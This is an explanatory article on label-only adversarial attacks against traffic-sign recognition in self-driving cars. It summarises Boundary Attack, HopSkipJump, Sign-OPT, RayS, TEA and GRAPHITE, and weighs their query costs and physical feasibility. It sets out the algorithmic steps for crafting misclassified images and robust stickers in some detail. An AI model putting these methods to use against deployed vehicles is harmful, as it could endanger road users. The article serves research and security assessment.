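# Label-only adversarial attacks on the camera perception of self-driving cars: how realistic they are, and which standards and rules address them

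## What is a label-only attack, and why were self-driving cars named as a target?

A label-only attack makes a computer vision model mislabel an image, using only the labels the model returns. The attacker submits an altered picture, gets back a label such as "stop sign", changes the picture a little and tries again. The aim is a picture that looks almost unchanged to a person but that the model gets wrong. Papers also call these attacks decision-based or hard-label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), of the University of Tübingen, introduced the best-known one, the Boundary Attack, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018. Their abstract gives autonomous cars as its one example of a real-world target.

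The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed to make a model misread it. The change can be tiny. Brendel and colleagues describe how VGG-19, an image-recognition network, might correctly label a photograph of a tiger cat but label it a bus after slight changes to the pixel values. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define the general problem roughly as follows. Given a model f and an original image x₀ with true label y₀, the attacker looks for an altered image x̃ within a small distance of the original, ‖x̃ − x₀‖ ≤ ε, such that f(x̃) ≠ y₀. This is an untargeted attack, because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer yₜ, so that f(x̃) = yₜ. An untargeted attack is enough to stop a model from recognising a stop sign, but making the model read it as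 a 200 km/h speed limit, an example from the 2018 paper's introduction, takes a targeted attack.

### Four kinds of access

An attacker's method depends on what they can find out about the model. A query is one input to the target model and the output it returns. A closed model is one whose architecture, weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data are not public, and carmakers do not usually publish this information. The table describes four positions an attacker can be in. Its last column gives the simple defences that Brendel and colleagues listed in 2017.

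| Access | What the attacker sees | What the attacker needs | Simple defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access (white-box) | Architecture and weights, and so the gradient: how a change in each pixel changes the model's error | A working copy of the model | Hide the gradient |
| Confidence scores (score-based) | A number for each class, for every query | Many queries, to estimate the gradient from the numbers | Add randomness inside the model |
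| Labels only (decision-based) | The final label for every query | Many queries, and one starting image that the model already misreads | None listed |
| No access to the target (transfer) | Nothing | A surrogate model, and data like the target's training data | Train the target on adversarial examples from several other models |

Security researchers usually call everything below the first row "black-box". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) considers black-box attacks the most practical kind, because they rely on "system interfaces readily available for normal use". That is true of a cloud service, which takes any picture from any customer and sends back an answer. But a car's normal interface is a windscreen and a dashboard, which don't let a user submit pictures in this way.

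Some attacks also fall between rows. Some researchers train the surrogate model on outputs collected from the target, which makes the attack part query and part transfer. In other cases, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

Most work on driving has assumed full knowledge of the target model (the top row). *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI components of driving systems. Of the attacks, 66.7% assumed full knowledge, 24.1% partial knowledge and 9.3% none. The attacks in the last group either transferred from a local model or needed no knowledge of any model, so none of them built an adversarial example from the target's labels. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) still starts from full knowledge,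 which it calls a common assumption in the field, and then tries transfer on two commercial systems.

### From lens to steering

A label is only an intermediate product in a car. Suppose a stop sign stands ahead.

The camera records the scene as a stream of frames. Software then cleans up the frames, corrects for the lens and lines them up in time with data from the other sensors, but they are still only pixels. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats this data processing as a separate stage between sensing and perception.

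An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector finds each object, draws a box around it and labels the box, normally with a confidence score. NIST points out that detectors are harder to fool, because the attacker has to beat the model in many overlapping boxes of different sizes. The experiments in the 2018 paper all concern classifiers.

A tracker then links detections from one frame to the next, so the car can keep track of a sign that the detector misses for a moment. Fusion combines the camera's detections with those from radar or lidar (laser ranging), if the car has them. This order is typical, but some designs fuse the raw sensor data earlier. The planner uses the resulting list of objects, the car's position and a prediction of what other road users will do to choose a path and a speed. Control software turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

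Something like a label first exists at the detector's output, inside the car's computer. It then passes through tracking and fusion, attached to an object with a position. After planning, the label is gone and only its effects remain, such as whether the car slows down. The dashboard may also show a copy, since *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes sign recognition as serving "drivers or control modules". A speed-limit symbol on the display is the closest thing to a returned label that an outsider can see without opening up the car's hardware, but it is a late, filtered version of the detector's output.

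Some cars may never produce a sign label, because in an end-to-end design a single network turns sensor data into a driving decision. These designs are now used beyond demonstrations, which Shen and colleagues described as their only use in 2022. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) cites Tesla's Full Self-Driving as an end-to-end system that relies on cameras alone, and *AD$^2$* (2026) studies black-box camera attacks specifically on end-to-end driving agents. A label-only attack can still work in principle without a sign label, because the Boundary Attack needs only a yes-or-no answer to each query, and Brendel and colleagues stress that almost any criterion will serve. An attacker could use whether the car braked, although that signal is slow and noisy.

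### Who is driving

"Self-driving car" covers two different arrangements. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for the subject, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both. At both levels the human is the driver and has to supervise all the time, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to a chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2022). Both levels are driver assistance in the broad sense, though SAE uses that term only for Level 1.

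At Levels 3 to 5, which are called automated driving, the system performs the complete driving task while engaged. A Level 3 system may still ask the person in the driver's seat to take over. A Level 4 system needs no driver but works only under set conditions, for example within one city. A Level 5 system has no such limits. Shen and colleagues give Tesla's Autopilot as an example of Level 2 and robotaxis as an example of Level 4.

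Two details of the standard matter for attacks on signs. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in the next street. Features that only inform or warn the driver fall outside the definition of driving automation, as does automatic emergency braking. A sign reader that only shows the speed limit therefore doesn't count as driving automation, even when it shares a camera with features that do. According to the American National Standards Institute's blog (ANSI, 2018), SAE discourages the term "autonomous vehicles" because such vehicles depend on communication and cooperation with the outside world.

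An attacker who makes a driver-assistance system misread a stop sign causes harm only if the human driver misses the sign too. Drivers do stop paying attention, but under SAE's definitions an inattentive driver still has the role of driver. In a robotaxi, there may be nobody in the front seat to notice the mistake.

### Pixels or objects

A digital attack changes the pixel values that the model receives. The Boundary Attack as published is digital, and it assumes that the attacker can set every pixel of every query exactly. On a moving car, the attacker would have to break into the car's computer and change the images between the camera and the model. An intruder with that much control would have simpler ways to cause harm than altering the image of a stop sign.

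A physical attack changes something in the scene, or in the light on its way to the sensor. Researchers have put printed patches on signs, stuck translucent film over the camera and projected light onto signs. Gupta and Passerone describe one experiment in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. In another, retroreflective patches showed up in a car's headlights at night but were inconspicuous by day. The attacker can't control the pixels exactly, but anyone with a ladder can reach the target.

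### The 2018 claim

Brendel and colleagues state that decision-based attacks are "applicable to real-world black-box models such as autonomous cars". Their argument rests largely on the drawbacks of other attacks. Gradient-based attacks need the model's internals, which outsiders to a deployed system seldom have. Score-based attacks need confidence values, which deployed systems rarely show. They object that transfer attacks require access to the training data and a cumbersome substitute model, and that defences against them can be effective. In a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, models trained on adversarial examples from several substitute models withstood nearly all the attacks.

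They add that label-only attacks work better against defences that hide information. They tested this on defensive distillation, a training method that cut the success of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. The method seemed to make the model robust, but it actually blocked those attacks by making the model's gradient vanish. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found adversarial changes on a distilled network for reading handwritten digits that were almost as small as those on an ordinary one.

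This is fair as a comparison between methods. A closed model that outsiders can query must return at least a label, so an attack that needs only labels is the one to worry about. But the paper also assumes that the attacker can observe the model's decision "for arbitrary inputs", and it doesn't show how anyone would do so with a car. Compared with a transfer attack, a label-only attack requires less knowledge of the training data but far more access to the target model, which may well be harder to get when the target is a car.

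For closed models, the researchers attacked two online image-recognition services sold by Clarifai. One recognised over 500 brand names and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai returns confidence scores, so the researchers withheld them from the attack and gave it only the name. They cropped each photograph, shrank it to 100 × 100 pixels and counted the attack as a success if the service returned a different name or none. The services were harder to attack than the public research models. A few images, including the Shell and SAP logos, needed changes about as small as those for the research models, with a mean squared error near 10⁻⁷, but most needed 10⁻³ to 10⁻², enough to leave slightly visible noise in some pictures.

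The attack worked against a model that the attackers could not inspect, but it involved no road sign, camera or vehicle. Later work attacked the same sort of target. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner and colleagues refined the Boundary Attack and fooled Google's cloud vision service with a few hundred queries.

### What has to be true for the claim to hold

For a label-only attack to endanger a car, four things have to be true together:

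1. An algorithm can find an adversarial example from labels alone, within a number of queries that the attacker can afford.
2. The result still works as a physical object, seen by a moving camera from changing distances and in changing light.
3. The attacker has some way of getting labels out of the car's model, or out of an identical copy.
4. The wrong label changes how the car drives, in a way that matters.

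The 2018 paper supplies the first, for images on a server. It offers nothing on the second, and the literature it started has mostly stayed digital. Yan and Yin list ten decision-based methods in their table of classic attacks and mark none of them as physical, but they compiled it as a table of digital methods, so it is better evidence of where the effort went than of what is possible. The third is the assumption about arbitrary inputs. On the fourth, Shen and colleagues found that only 25.4% of the studies in their survey tested the effect on driving, and the share was 7.4% for camera object detection, the most heavily studied component.

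The conditions also depend on one another. The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image when the researchers let it run to the end on ResNet-50, a standard research network, while NIST says recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000. An attacker with enough money and time could make either number of queries on a cloud service. But if each query meant printing a sign and driving past it, at five minutes a time, 1,000 queries would take about 83 hours, and 1.2 million would take more than eleven years without a break.

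## How can an attacker find an adversarial image from labels alone?

To a model, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for research models, has three values per pixel and so 150,528 numbers, which makes it a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions, each with its own label. The attacker starts with a picture x* that the model reads correctly and looks for the nearest point with a different label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the problem as

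minimise d(x′, x*) subject to φ(x′) = 1

where d measures the size of the change, and φ(x′) is +1 if the model misreads x′ and −1 if it doesn't. In a targeted attack, φ(x′) is +1 only when the model returns the particular label that the attacker wants. One query gives the value of φ at one point.

Papers mainly measure the change to an image by its L2 or L∞ distance. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in these papers, so an L∞ limit of 0.05 lets every value change by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An L2 distance of 3 on a 224 × 224 picture, if spread evenly, is about 2 steps per value.

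Finding an adversarial image from labels alone is hard because most queries return the label the attacker already had. With confidence scores, an attacker could see that a small change had lowered "stop sign" from 0.98 to 0.97 and build on it, but with only labels, the attacker gets "stop sign" both times. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that label-only attacks have to search close to the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, because only there do small changes affect the label. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from a picture that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original, while most other attacks start from the original and alter it until the label changes.

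### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted attack from noise. They draw every pixel value at random and try again if the model happens to return the original label. For a targeted attack they start from an ordinary photograph of the target class. Either way the starting picture looks nothing like the original, and the attack then repeats these steps:

1. Add a small random change to the current picture, its size a fraction δ of the current distance to the original.
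2. Adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. This makes the change a sideways move, on a sphere around the original.
3. Query the model. If it no longer misreads the picture, throw the change away and draw another.
4. If it still misreads the picture, move a small fraction ε of the distance straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new picture if the model still misreads it.

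The attack adjusts both δ and ε. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of small sideways moves should stay on the misread side. If far fewer do, the moves are too big and the attack reduces δ. If half or more do, it can increase δ. It also reduces ε when too few of the moves towards the original succeed. The search ends when ε is close to zero, because the image can then get no closer to the original.

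Progress is quick at first and then very slow. In one untargeted example, the mean squared error against the original started at 0.14, a typical change of about 95 brightness steps per value. It fell to 0.008 after 1,053 queries (23 steps), 0.00011 after 4,513 (under 3 steps) and 0.0000012 after 200,667 (about a quarter of a step). Most of the 1.2 million queries the attack needed to finish therefore went to refinements that nobody could see. In a targeted example, the attack turned a picture of a Dalmatian into one of a tiger cat while the model kept labelling it "Dalmatian". After around 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat.

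At the end of such a run, the changes are about as small as those from attacks with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the median squared error was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both of which use the gradient. But DeepFool needed only about 44 passes through the network, so working without the gradient took roughly 27,000 times as much computation. The walk can also miss the smallest change. Ten runs on the same picture ended at two different solutions, one with about twice the squared error of the other.

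### HopSkipJump

A failed move in the Boundary Attack shows that the correct label lies in that direction, but the attack uses this information only to tune its step size. HopSkipJump, designed by Chen and colleagues, uses failed and successful moves together to estimate which way the boundary faces. Each round has four parts.

**Searching for the boundary.** The attacker draws a straight line from the misread picture to the original and queries the midpoint. If the model misreads the midpoint, the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original. Otherwise, it lies in the other half. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.

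**Estimate the normal.** The normal is the direction at right angles to the boundary, here pointing into the misread region. From the boundary point x, the attacker sends out B probes, each a tiny distance δ away in a random direction u_b of length 1, and computes

n̂ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

The attacker averages the probe directions, weighting each by +1 if the model misreads the probe and −1 if it reads the probe correctly. The sideways parts tend to cancel out, leaving a direction along the normal.

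The attacker moves from the boundary point along n̂, into the misread region. In round t, the step length starts at the current distance to the original image divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the model misreads the resulting image.

**Search again.** A new binary search runs from there towards the original, and reaches the boundary at a different place.

Chen and colleagues use 100 probes in the first round and increase the count in proportion to √t, where t is the round number. The binary search always stops slightly on the misread side, so more probes return +1 than −1. Subtracting the average result from every weight corrects for this small bias and makes the estimate less noisy.

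An attacker can get closer to the original by first stepping away from it. An example with two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, shows why. Suppose the model labels an image "stop" whenever x₁ + 2x₂ is below 4. The original is (0, 0), and the attacker starts from the misread point (4, 4), which is 5.66 away.

The binary search queries (2, 2), which the model misreads, then (1, 1), which it reads as "stop", then (1.5, 1.5), and so on. It closes in on (1.33, 1.33), at a distance of 1.89. Four probes from that point might give these answers:

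| Probe direction | Label | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | not "stop" | +1 | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | "stop" | −1 | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | not "stop" | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | "stop" | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The contributions average (0.2, 0.6), which becomes (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. The true normal is (0.45, 0.89), so the estimate from four labels is off by about 8 degrees.

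A step of length 1 along the true normal leads to (1.78, 2.23), which is further from the original than before. But the straight line from there back to (0, 0) crosses the boundary at (1.14, 1.43), which is only 1.83 from the original. The nearest misread point is (0.8, 1.6), at a distance of 1.79, so one round has closed more than half of the gap. HopSkipJump's own rule would make the first step 1.89 long and reduce the distance to 1.81.

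The attack stops improving the image when the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. Chen and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to such a point if the attacker knows the exact gradient. A curved boundary can have several such points, some further from the original image than others.

Real pictures are much harder to attack than this example because they have many more dimensions. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the normal, so a single label gives very little information about it. A calculation for a flat boundary shows that the average of 100 probes is still about 89 degrees away from the true normal. Each step therefore moves mostly along the boundary and only slightly in the right direction, so the attack takes thousands of queries.

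### Searching over directions

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced an attack, usually called OPT, that searches for the direction in which the label changes closest to the original image. Let g(θ) be the distance from the original at which the label changes in direction θ. In the two-pixel example, g is 1.89 in the direction (1, 1) and 1.79 in the direction (1, 2). Searching for the smallest g is easier than working with labels directly because g usually varies smoothly with θ, whereas a label jumps from one value to another.

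The drawback is that each value of g takes a binary search of tens of queries, and the attacker has to measure g for many slightly different directions to find out which way it slopes. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that OPT needs about 20,000 queries per image.

Sign-OPT needs only one query per direction because it checks only whether g goes up or down. The attacker turns slightly to a new direction, keeps the old distance and queries the point there. If the model misclassifies it, the boundary must be closer in the new direction. For example, if the direction is (1, 1) and g = 1.89, turning to (0.9, 1.1) at the same distance gives the point (1.19, 1.46). There x₁ + 2x₂ is 4.11, so the model no longer outputs "stop", and the boundary is closer in the new direction. Sign-OPT tries 200 random turns, averages them with weights of +1 where g grew and −1 where it shrank,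 and moves θ the opposite way. This averaging is much like HopSkipJump's, but it is applied to the direction of the line rather than to a point on the boundary.

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches for a direction without estimating slopes. It uses the L∞ distance, where the best changes tend to move every value up or down by the full permitted amount, so it treats a direction as a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all plus signs and flips them in blocks, first the whole list, then halves, then quarters, and so on. After each flip, the attacker makes one query at the shortest distance found so far. If the model labels that picture correctly, the flip can't be an improvement, and the attacker drops it after that single query. If the model mislabels it, the attacker runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance. Flipping in blocks saves queries because neighbouring pixels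 often need to move the same way.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The methods above date from 2017 to 2020. Recent work has mostly tried to get more out of the first few hundred queries.

*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, AAAI 2025) showed that an attacker can skip most of the binary searches in RayS. The attack flips two different blocks to get two candidate directions and tests both at the same strength. If the model misclassifies only one candidate, that one is better, and the attacker doesn't need to know exactly where either boundary lies. If the model misclassifies both, the attacker lowers the strength and tests again. If the model then classifies both correctly, the attacker raises the strength.

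The best strength for the test is one at which each candidate has an even chance of fooling the model. If the two are independent, the test separates them half the time, so a comparison takes two tests on average, or four queries. A binary search in RayS took about ten. ADBA-md, the refined version of the attack, estimates the best strength from the distribution of boundary distances and used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in the experiments.

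*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2025) presents TEA, a method for targeted attacks, in which the attacker starts from a real picture of something else. In one example, the attacker has a picture of a bee-eater and wants it to look like a spoonbill while the model still answers "bee-eater". Most earlier methods spend their first queries probing the boundary, which is wasteful while the two pictures are still far apart. TEA instead uses a standard filter to find the edges in the bee-eater picture. It leaves the edges alone, because models rely heavily on them, and blends the smooth areas towards the spoonbill. In this example, fifteen queries cut the distance between the pictures by about 20%. The attacker then does the same in small patches until 25 attempts in a row bring no improvement, and switches to CGBA-H,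 an older method that follows the boundary.

An attacker can also use fewer queries with the help of a surrogate model. Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024), in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, used a pretrained surrogate to guide a label-only search. They report about five times the success rate of the methods they compared it with, especially at limits as low as 100 and 250 queries. However, the attacker then needs a model that resembles the target, which is part of what the Boundary Attack was meant to avoid.

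Researchers are still studying the search over directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses the same objective as RayS for untargeted attacks, and *GuidedRay* (2026) addresses targeted ones. The first paper's threat model gives an online API as its example of how an attacker would get labels.

### How many queries for how small a change

All the results in the table are for photographs from ImageNet, a research collection with 1,000 classes, and for models with no special defence. "Any" means an untargeted attack. Where a row lists several query counts, its results are in the same order.

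| Attack | Wrong label | Model and image size | Measure of success | Queries per image | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Median L2 distance | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 36.86 / 31.95 / 2.71 | Chen and colleagues |
| OPT | Any | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Median L2 distance | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 33.60 / 13.91 / 5.26 | Chen and colleagues |
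| HopSkipJump | Any | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Median L2 distance | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 9.75 / 2.30 / 0.84 | Chen and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | Targeted | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Median L2 distance | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 71.99 / 38.79 / 10.95 | Chen and colleagues |
| Boundary Attack | Any | ResNet-50, size not stated | Share of images with L2 below 3.0 | 4,000 / 30,000 / 160,000 | 0% / 16.6% / 41.6% | Cheng and colleagues |
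| Sign-OPT | Any | ResNet-50, size not stated | Share of images with L2 below 3.0 | 4,000 / 30,000 / 160,000 | 8% / 50% / 90% | Cheng and colleagues |
| RayS | Any | ResNet-50, size not stated | L∞ within 0.05 | Mean 574, median 296 | 99.8% of images | Chen and Gu |
| ADBA-md | Any | ResNet-50, size not stated | L∞ within 0.05 | Mean 686, median 273 | 99.5% of images | Wang and colleagues |
| TEA | Targeted | Four models, 224 × 224 | L2 distance cut by 60% | Mean 251 | Next-best attack: 845 queries | Swaminathan and Akgün |
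| TEA, then CGBA-H | Targeted | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Median L2 distance | 1,000 / 5,000 / 20,000 | 41.11 / 18.34 / 4.01 | Swaminathan and Akgün |

Query counts have fallen since 2017, but by less than the table suggests, because the measures of success differ. RayS and ADBA-md change every pixel value by up to 0.05, which adds up to an L2 distance of about 19 on a 224 × 224 picture. That is more than six times the limit in the Sign-OPT experiments and about twice the distance that HopSkipJump reached with 1,000 queries. An attacker needs a few hundred queries if faint noise is acceptable, but still needs thousands to make the change invisible.

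Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones. HopSkipJump with 20,000 queries left a larger targeted change (10.95) than the untargeted one it found with 1,000 (9.75). TEA's 251 queries only cut a very large distance by 60%. After about 600 queries on ResNet-50, the median distance was still 45.6, or roughly 30 brightness steps per value, which is clearly visible. TEA's early lead was also gone by 10,000 queries, when AHA, an older method, had reached 8.60 on the same model, slightly better than the 8.80 of TEA with CGBA-H. An attacker should therefore need far fewer queries to make a model fail to recognize a stop sign than to make it output a particular speed limit.

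Comparisons between rival attacks deserve some suspicion, because an old attack tends to do worse when tested by people presenting a new one. Chen and colleagues report a median L∞ distance of 0.017 for HopSkipJump after 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, so it must have brought well over half of their images within 0.05. Yet when Chen and Gu compared it with RayS, it brought only 19.9% of images within 0.05 in 10,000 queries, and Wang and colleagues got 12.7%. In Swaminathan and Akgün's targeted tests it barely worked, with a median L2 distance of 79.6 after 20,000 queries, whereas its inventors had reported 10.95. Different images, models or settings may explain some of these gaps.

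RayS also needed more queries than first reported. It averaged 1,244 in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, more than double the 574 that Chen and Gu had reported five years earlier. ADBA-md averaged 686 in the same experiments, far fewer than RayS needed there but more than Chen and Gu's figure. Its improvement over RayS is probably real, since both attacks ran on the same images, but the absolute query counts could easily be off by a factor of two.

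Defences also affect how well these attacks work. Chen and Gu also ran RayS, with up to 40,000 queries per image, against a model that had been trained on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. The images were 32 × 32 pixel pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and the L∞ limit was 0.031. The model's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, so it still classified more than half of the images correctly under an attack that almost never fails on an undefended model. Gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy only slightly further, to about 51%. Some other defences were less effective. One model kept 72.8% accuracy under a standard gradient attack but only 44.5% under RayS, which suggests that its defence had mainly interfered with the attacker's use of the gradient.

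NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for recent methods is therefore about right for an untargeted attack on an undefended classifier, if faint noise is acceptable. Google's cloud vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, as Chen and colleagues note, so 20,000 queries would take about 11 minutes. If each query instead required a five-minute drive past a printed sign, ADBA-md's median of 273 queries would take about 23 hours, and a targeted attack with 10,000 queries would take about five weeks.

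Even those times are optimistic, because every count is for a model that receives exactly the pixels the attacker chose. Resizing or compressing the image first can erase changes this small, and no printer or camera reproduces them exactly. GRAPHITE, a label-only attack designed for physical objects, instead searches for stickers that fool the model.

### When the model returns boxes

When attacking a detector, a label-only attacker sees each box's position and label but not its confidence score. The attacker first has to decide what counts as success. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected. If the object is a stop sign, φ is +1 when no box labelled "stop sign" overlaps it. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that isn't there, so φ is +1 when a box with the chosen label appears in the chosen place.

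With a yes-or-no rule like this, the search could stay the same. The attacker still needs a starting picture that meets the rule. For a hiding attack, they can easily make one by covering the sign with noise.

The search is likely to be slower, though, because a detector proposes several overlapping boxes for each object. A clean-up stage called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes its neighbours. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack* (2022) names this as one of the two main obstacles to attacking a closed detector. If the attacker weakens the top-scoring box, a neighbour with a nearly equal score takes its place, and the output barely changes. For a label-only attacker, φ stays at −1 until all of those boxes are gone, so the attacker can't tell before then whether the attack is making progress.

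Unlike label-only attacks, score-based attacks can measure how far the confidence falls. *Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack*, which relies on boxes and confidence values, tentatively claimed to be the first query-based attack on closed detectors. It appeared more than four years after the Boundary Attack. A few months later, *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) claimed better results on a wider range of detectors.

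*Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, 2025) presents BlackCAtt, a tool that can attack an object detector using only the position and label of each bounding box. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that is enough to cause the detection, then alters only those pixels. This greatly narrows the search because the attacker can ignore most of the image. On standard benchmarks, the attacks that used only positions and labels were comparable to or better than those of other black-box methods.

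BlackCAtt can also improve other attacks by using confidence scores where they are available. Combining it with the score-based SquareAttack cut the average L0 distance, which measures how many pixels change, from 0.987 to 0.072 at a similar success rate. Because that attack uses scores, the reduction is weak evidence about an attacker who sees only labels. The label-only result does show that boxes don't always prevent an attack, at least for single benchmark images that the attacker can edit pixel by pixel.

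## Can such an attack survive printing, distance and changing light?

The attacks described so far give the model exact pixel values. To attack through a road sign, an attacker has to print the altered picture. A camera on a moving car then turns it back into pixels, under sunlight or headlights, and software crops and resizes the image. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) calls this a digital-physical-digital conversion and warns that it weakens adversarial examples.

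### Why the smallest changes get lost

Classifiers in sign research commonly accept images of 32 × 32 pixels. If a stop sign 76 cm across fills such an image, each pixel averages over a patch of sign about 2.4 cm wide, so finer detail is lost before the image reaches the model. The pixel grid also lands on a slightly different part of the sign in every frame.

The changes can be very small. The Boundary Attack ended with a change of a quarter of a brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so most of that change would disappear when the attacker saved the file, even before printing.

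A label-only attack that looks for the smallest change ends up just across the decision boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat there, about half of all small random disturbances will push the picture back to the correct label. A physical attack therefore has to go further past the boundary, which takes a bigger change. *The Outline of Deception* notes that physical attacks often need larger changes because of deformation and lighting. According to *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024), few attacks that rely on faint changes to the image work in the real world.

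Adversarial examples can keep fooling models in the physical world with only a slight drop in success, according to early work by Kurakin and colleagues cited in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024). The drop can be much larger for a label-only attack. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of OPT, the search over directions described earlier, on 90 pairs of traffic signs. The search found a working picture for every pair, but under simulated changes of angle, distance and lighting, those pictures fooled the model in an average of 1.5% of views.

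### Optimising over simulated views

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker stops asking whether one picture fools the model and asks in what share of views it does. Feng and colleagues call this share transform-robustness. For a sign x, a change δ and a model F, it is

TR(δ) = E[ F(t(x + δ)) = y ]

where t is a random view that may rotate, shrink, blur or brighten the picture, y is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over views, counting 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Nobody can try every view, so the attacker samples some. If 86 of 100 random views give the wanted label, the estimate is 86%.

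An attacker with full access to the model can optimize a sticker for many views with little extra computation, by computing the gradient for one random view at each step and letting the views average out over many steps. An attacker who sees only labels has to submit each view as a separate query, so comparing 1,000 candidate stickers under 100 views each takes 100,000 queries. Using fewer views saves queries but makes the estimate of each sticker's success rate noisier. At a true success rate of 80%, 100 views give a standard error of 4 percentage points, and halving that error takes four times as many views.

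Woitschek and Schneider (2023), of the car-parts supplier ZF, show in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* how quickly the number of labels an attack needs can grow. They attacked a classifier trained on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public research dataset. To get a graded signal from labels alone, they added random noise to a picture h times and counted how often the model returned the wanted label. They estimated the gradient by comparing this count at 2,000 pairs of nearby points. One step of the search therefore takes 2 × 2,000 × h labels, which is 20,000 for h = 5 and 200,000 for h = 50.

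Across 1,000 simulated views, the model classified the altered stop sign as a 60 km/h limit 84.3% of the time with h = 5 and 90.6% with h = 50. The same search using confidence scores, at 4,000 queries per step, reached 92.7%, and an attack with full access to the model reached 98.2%. However, these patterns could cover the whole sign, with no limit on how visible they were.

Woitschek and Schneider also used the labels to train a surrogate model, which they then attacked with full access. The resulting patterns fooled the original model in 77.3% to 95.8% of simulated views, depending on the surrogate's design and training pictures. The best result beat the direct search. An attacker with a good surrogate can also design stickers for other signs without querying the original model again.

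They left out attacks like the Boundary Attack, writing that such methods can't be incorporated into their framework for physical attacks. That claim seems a little too strong, because Feng and colleagues did combine OPT with simulated views. They counted a picture as misread only if it fooled the model in at least 80% of the views, and the attack took nearly two million queries per pair of signs.

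### GRAPHITE

GRAPHITE was, as far as its inventors knew, the first physical attack that needs only labels. It looks for a sticker that is small and works from many views. Let M be the mask, the set of pixels that the sticker covers, and |M| its size. The attacker tries to

minimise λ · |M| − TR(M, δ)

where λ sets how much a smaller sticker is worth compared with a more reliable one. Feng and colleagues prove that finding the best mask is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They settle for a good mask instead, in two stages.

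The first stage decides the sticker's shape. In effect, the attacker lays a copy of a 30 km/h sign over a stop sign and cuts away as much of the copy as possible while the model still classifies the sign as 30 km/h. To rank parts of the copy by importance, the attacker divides it into overlapping squares of 4 × 4 pixels, removes each in turn and measures how far transform-robustness falls. A binary search then discards as many unimportant squares as possible while keeping robustness at 85% or more. Finally, the attacker tests the remaining squares one by one and drops any whose removal improves the objective, as long as robustness stays above 65%.

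The second stage, called boosting, keeps the shape and changes the colours. The attacker tries ten random colour changes, measures robustness after each, and shifts the colours towards the changes that raise it. With 100 views per measurement, each step takes about 1,000 queries, so the limit of 20,000 allows about 20 steps.

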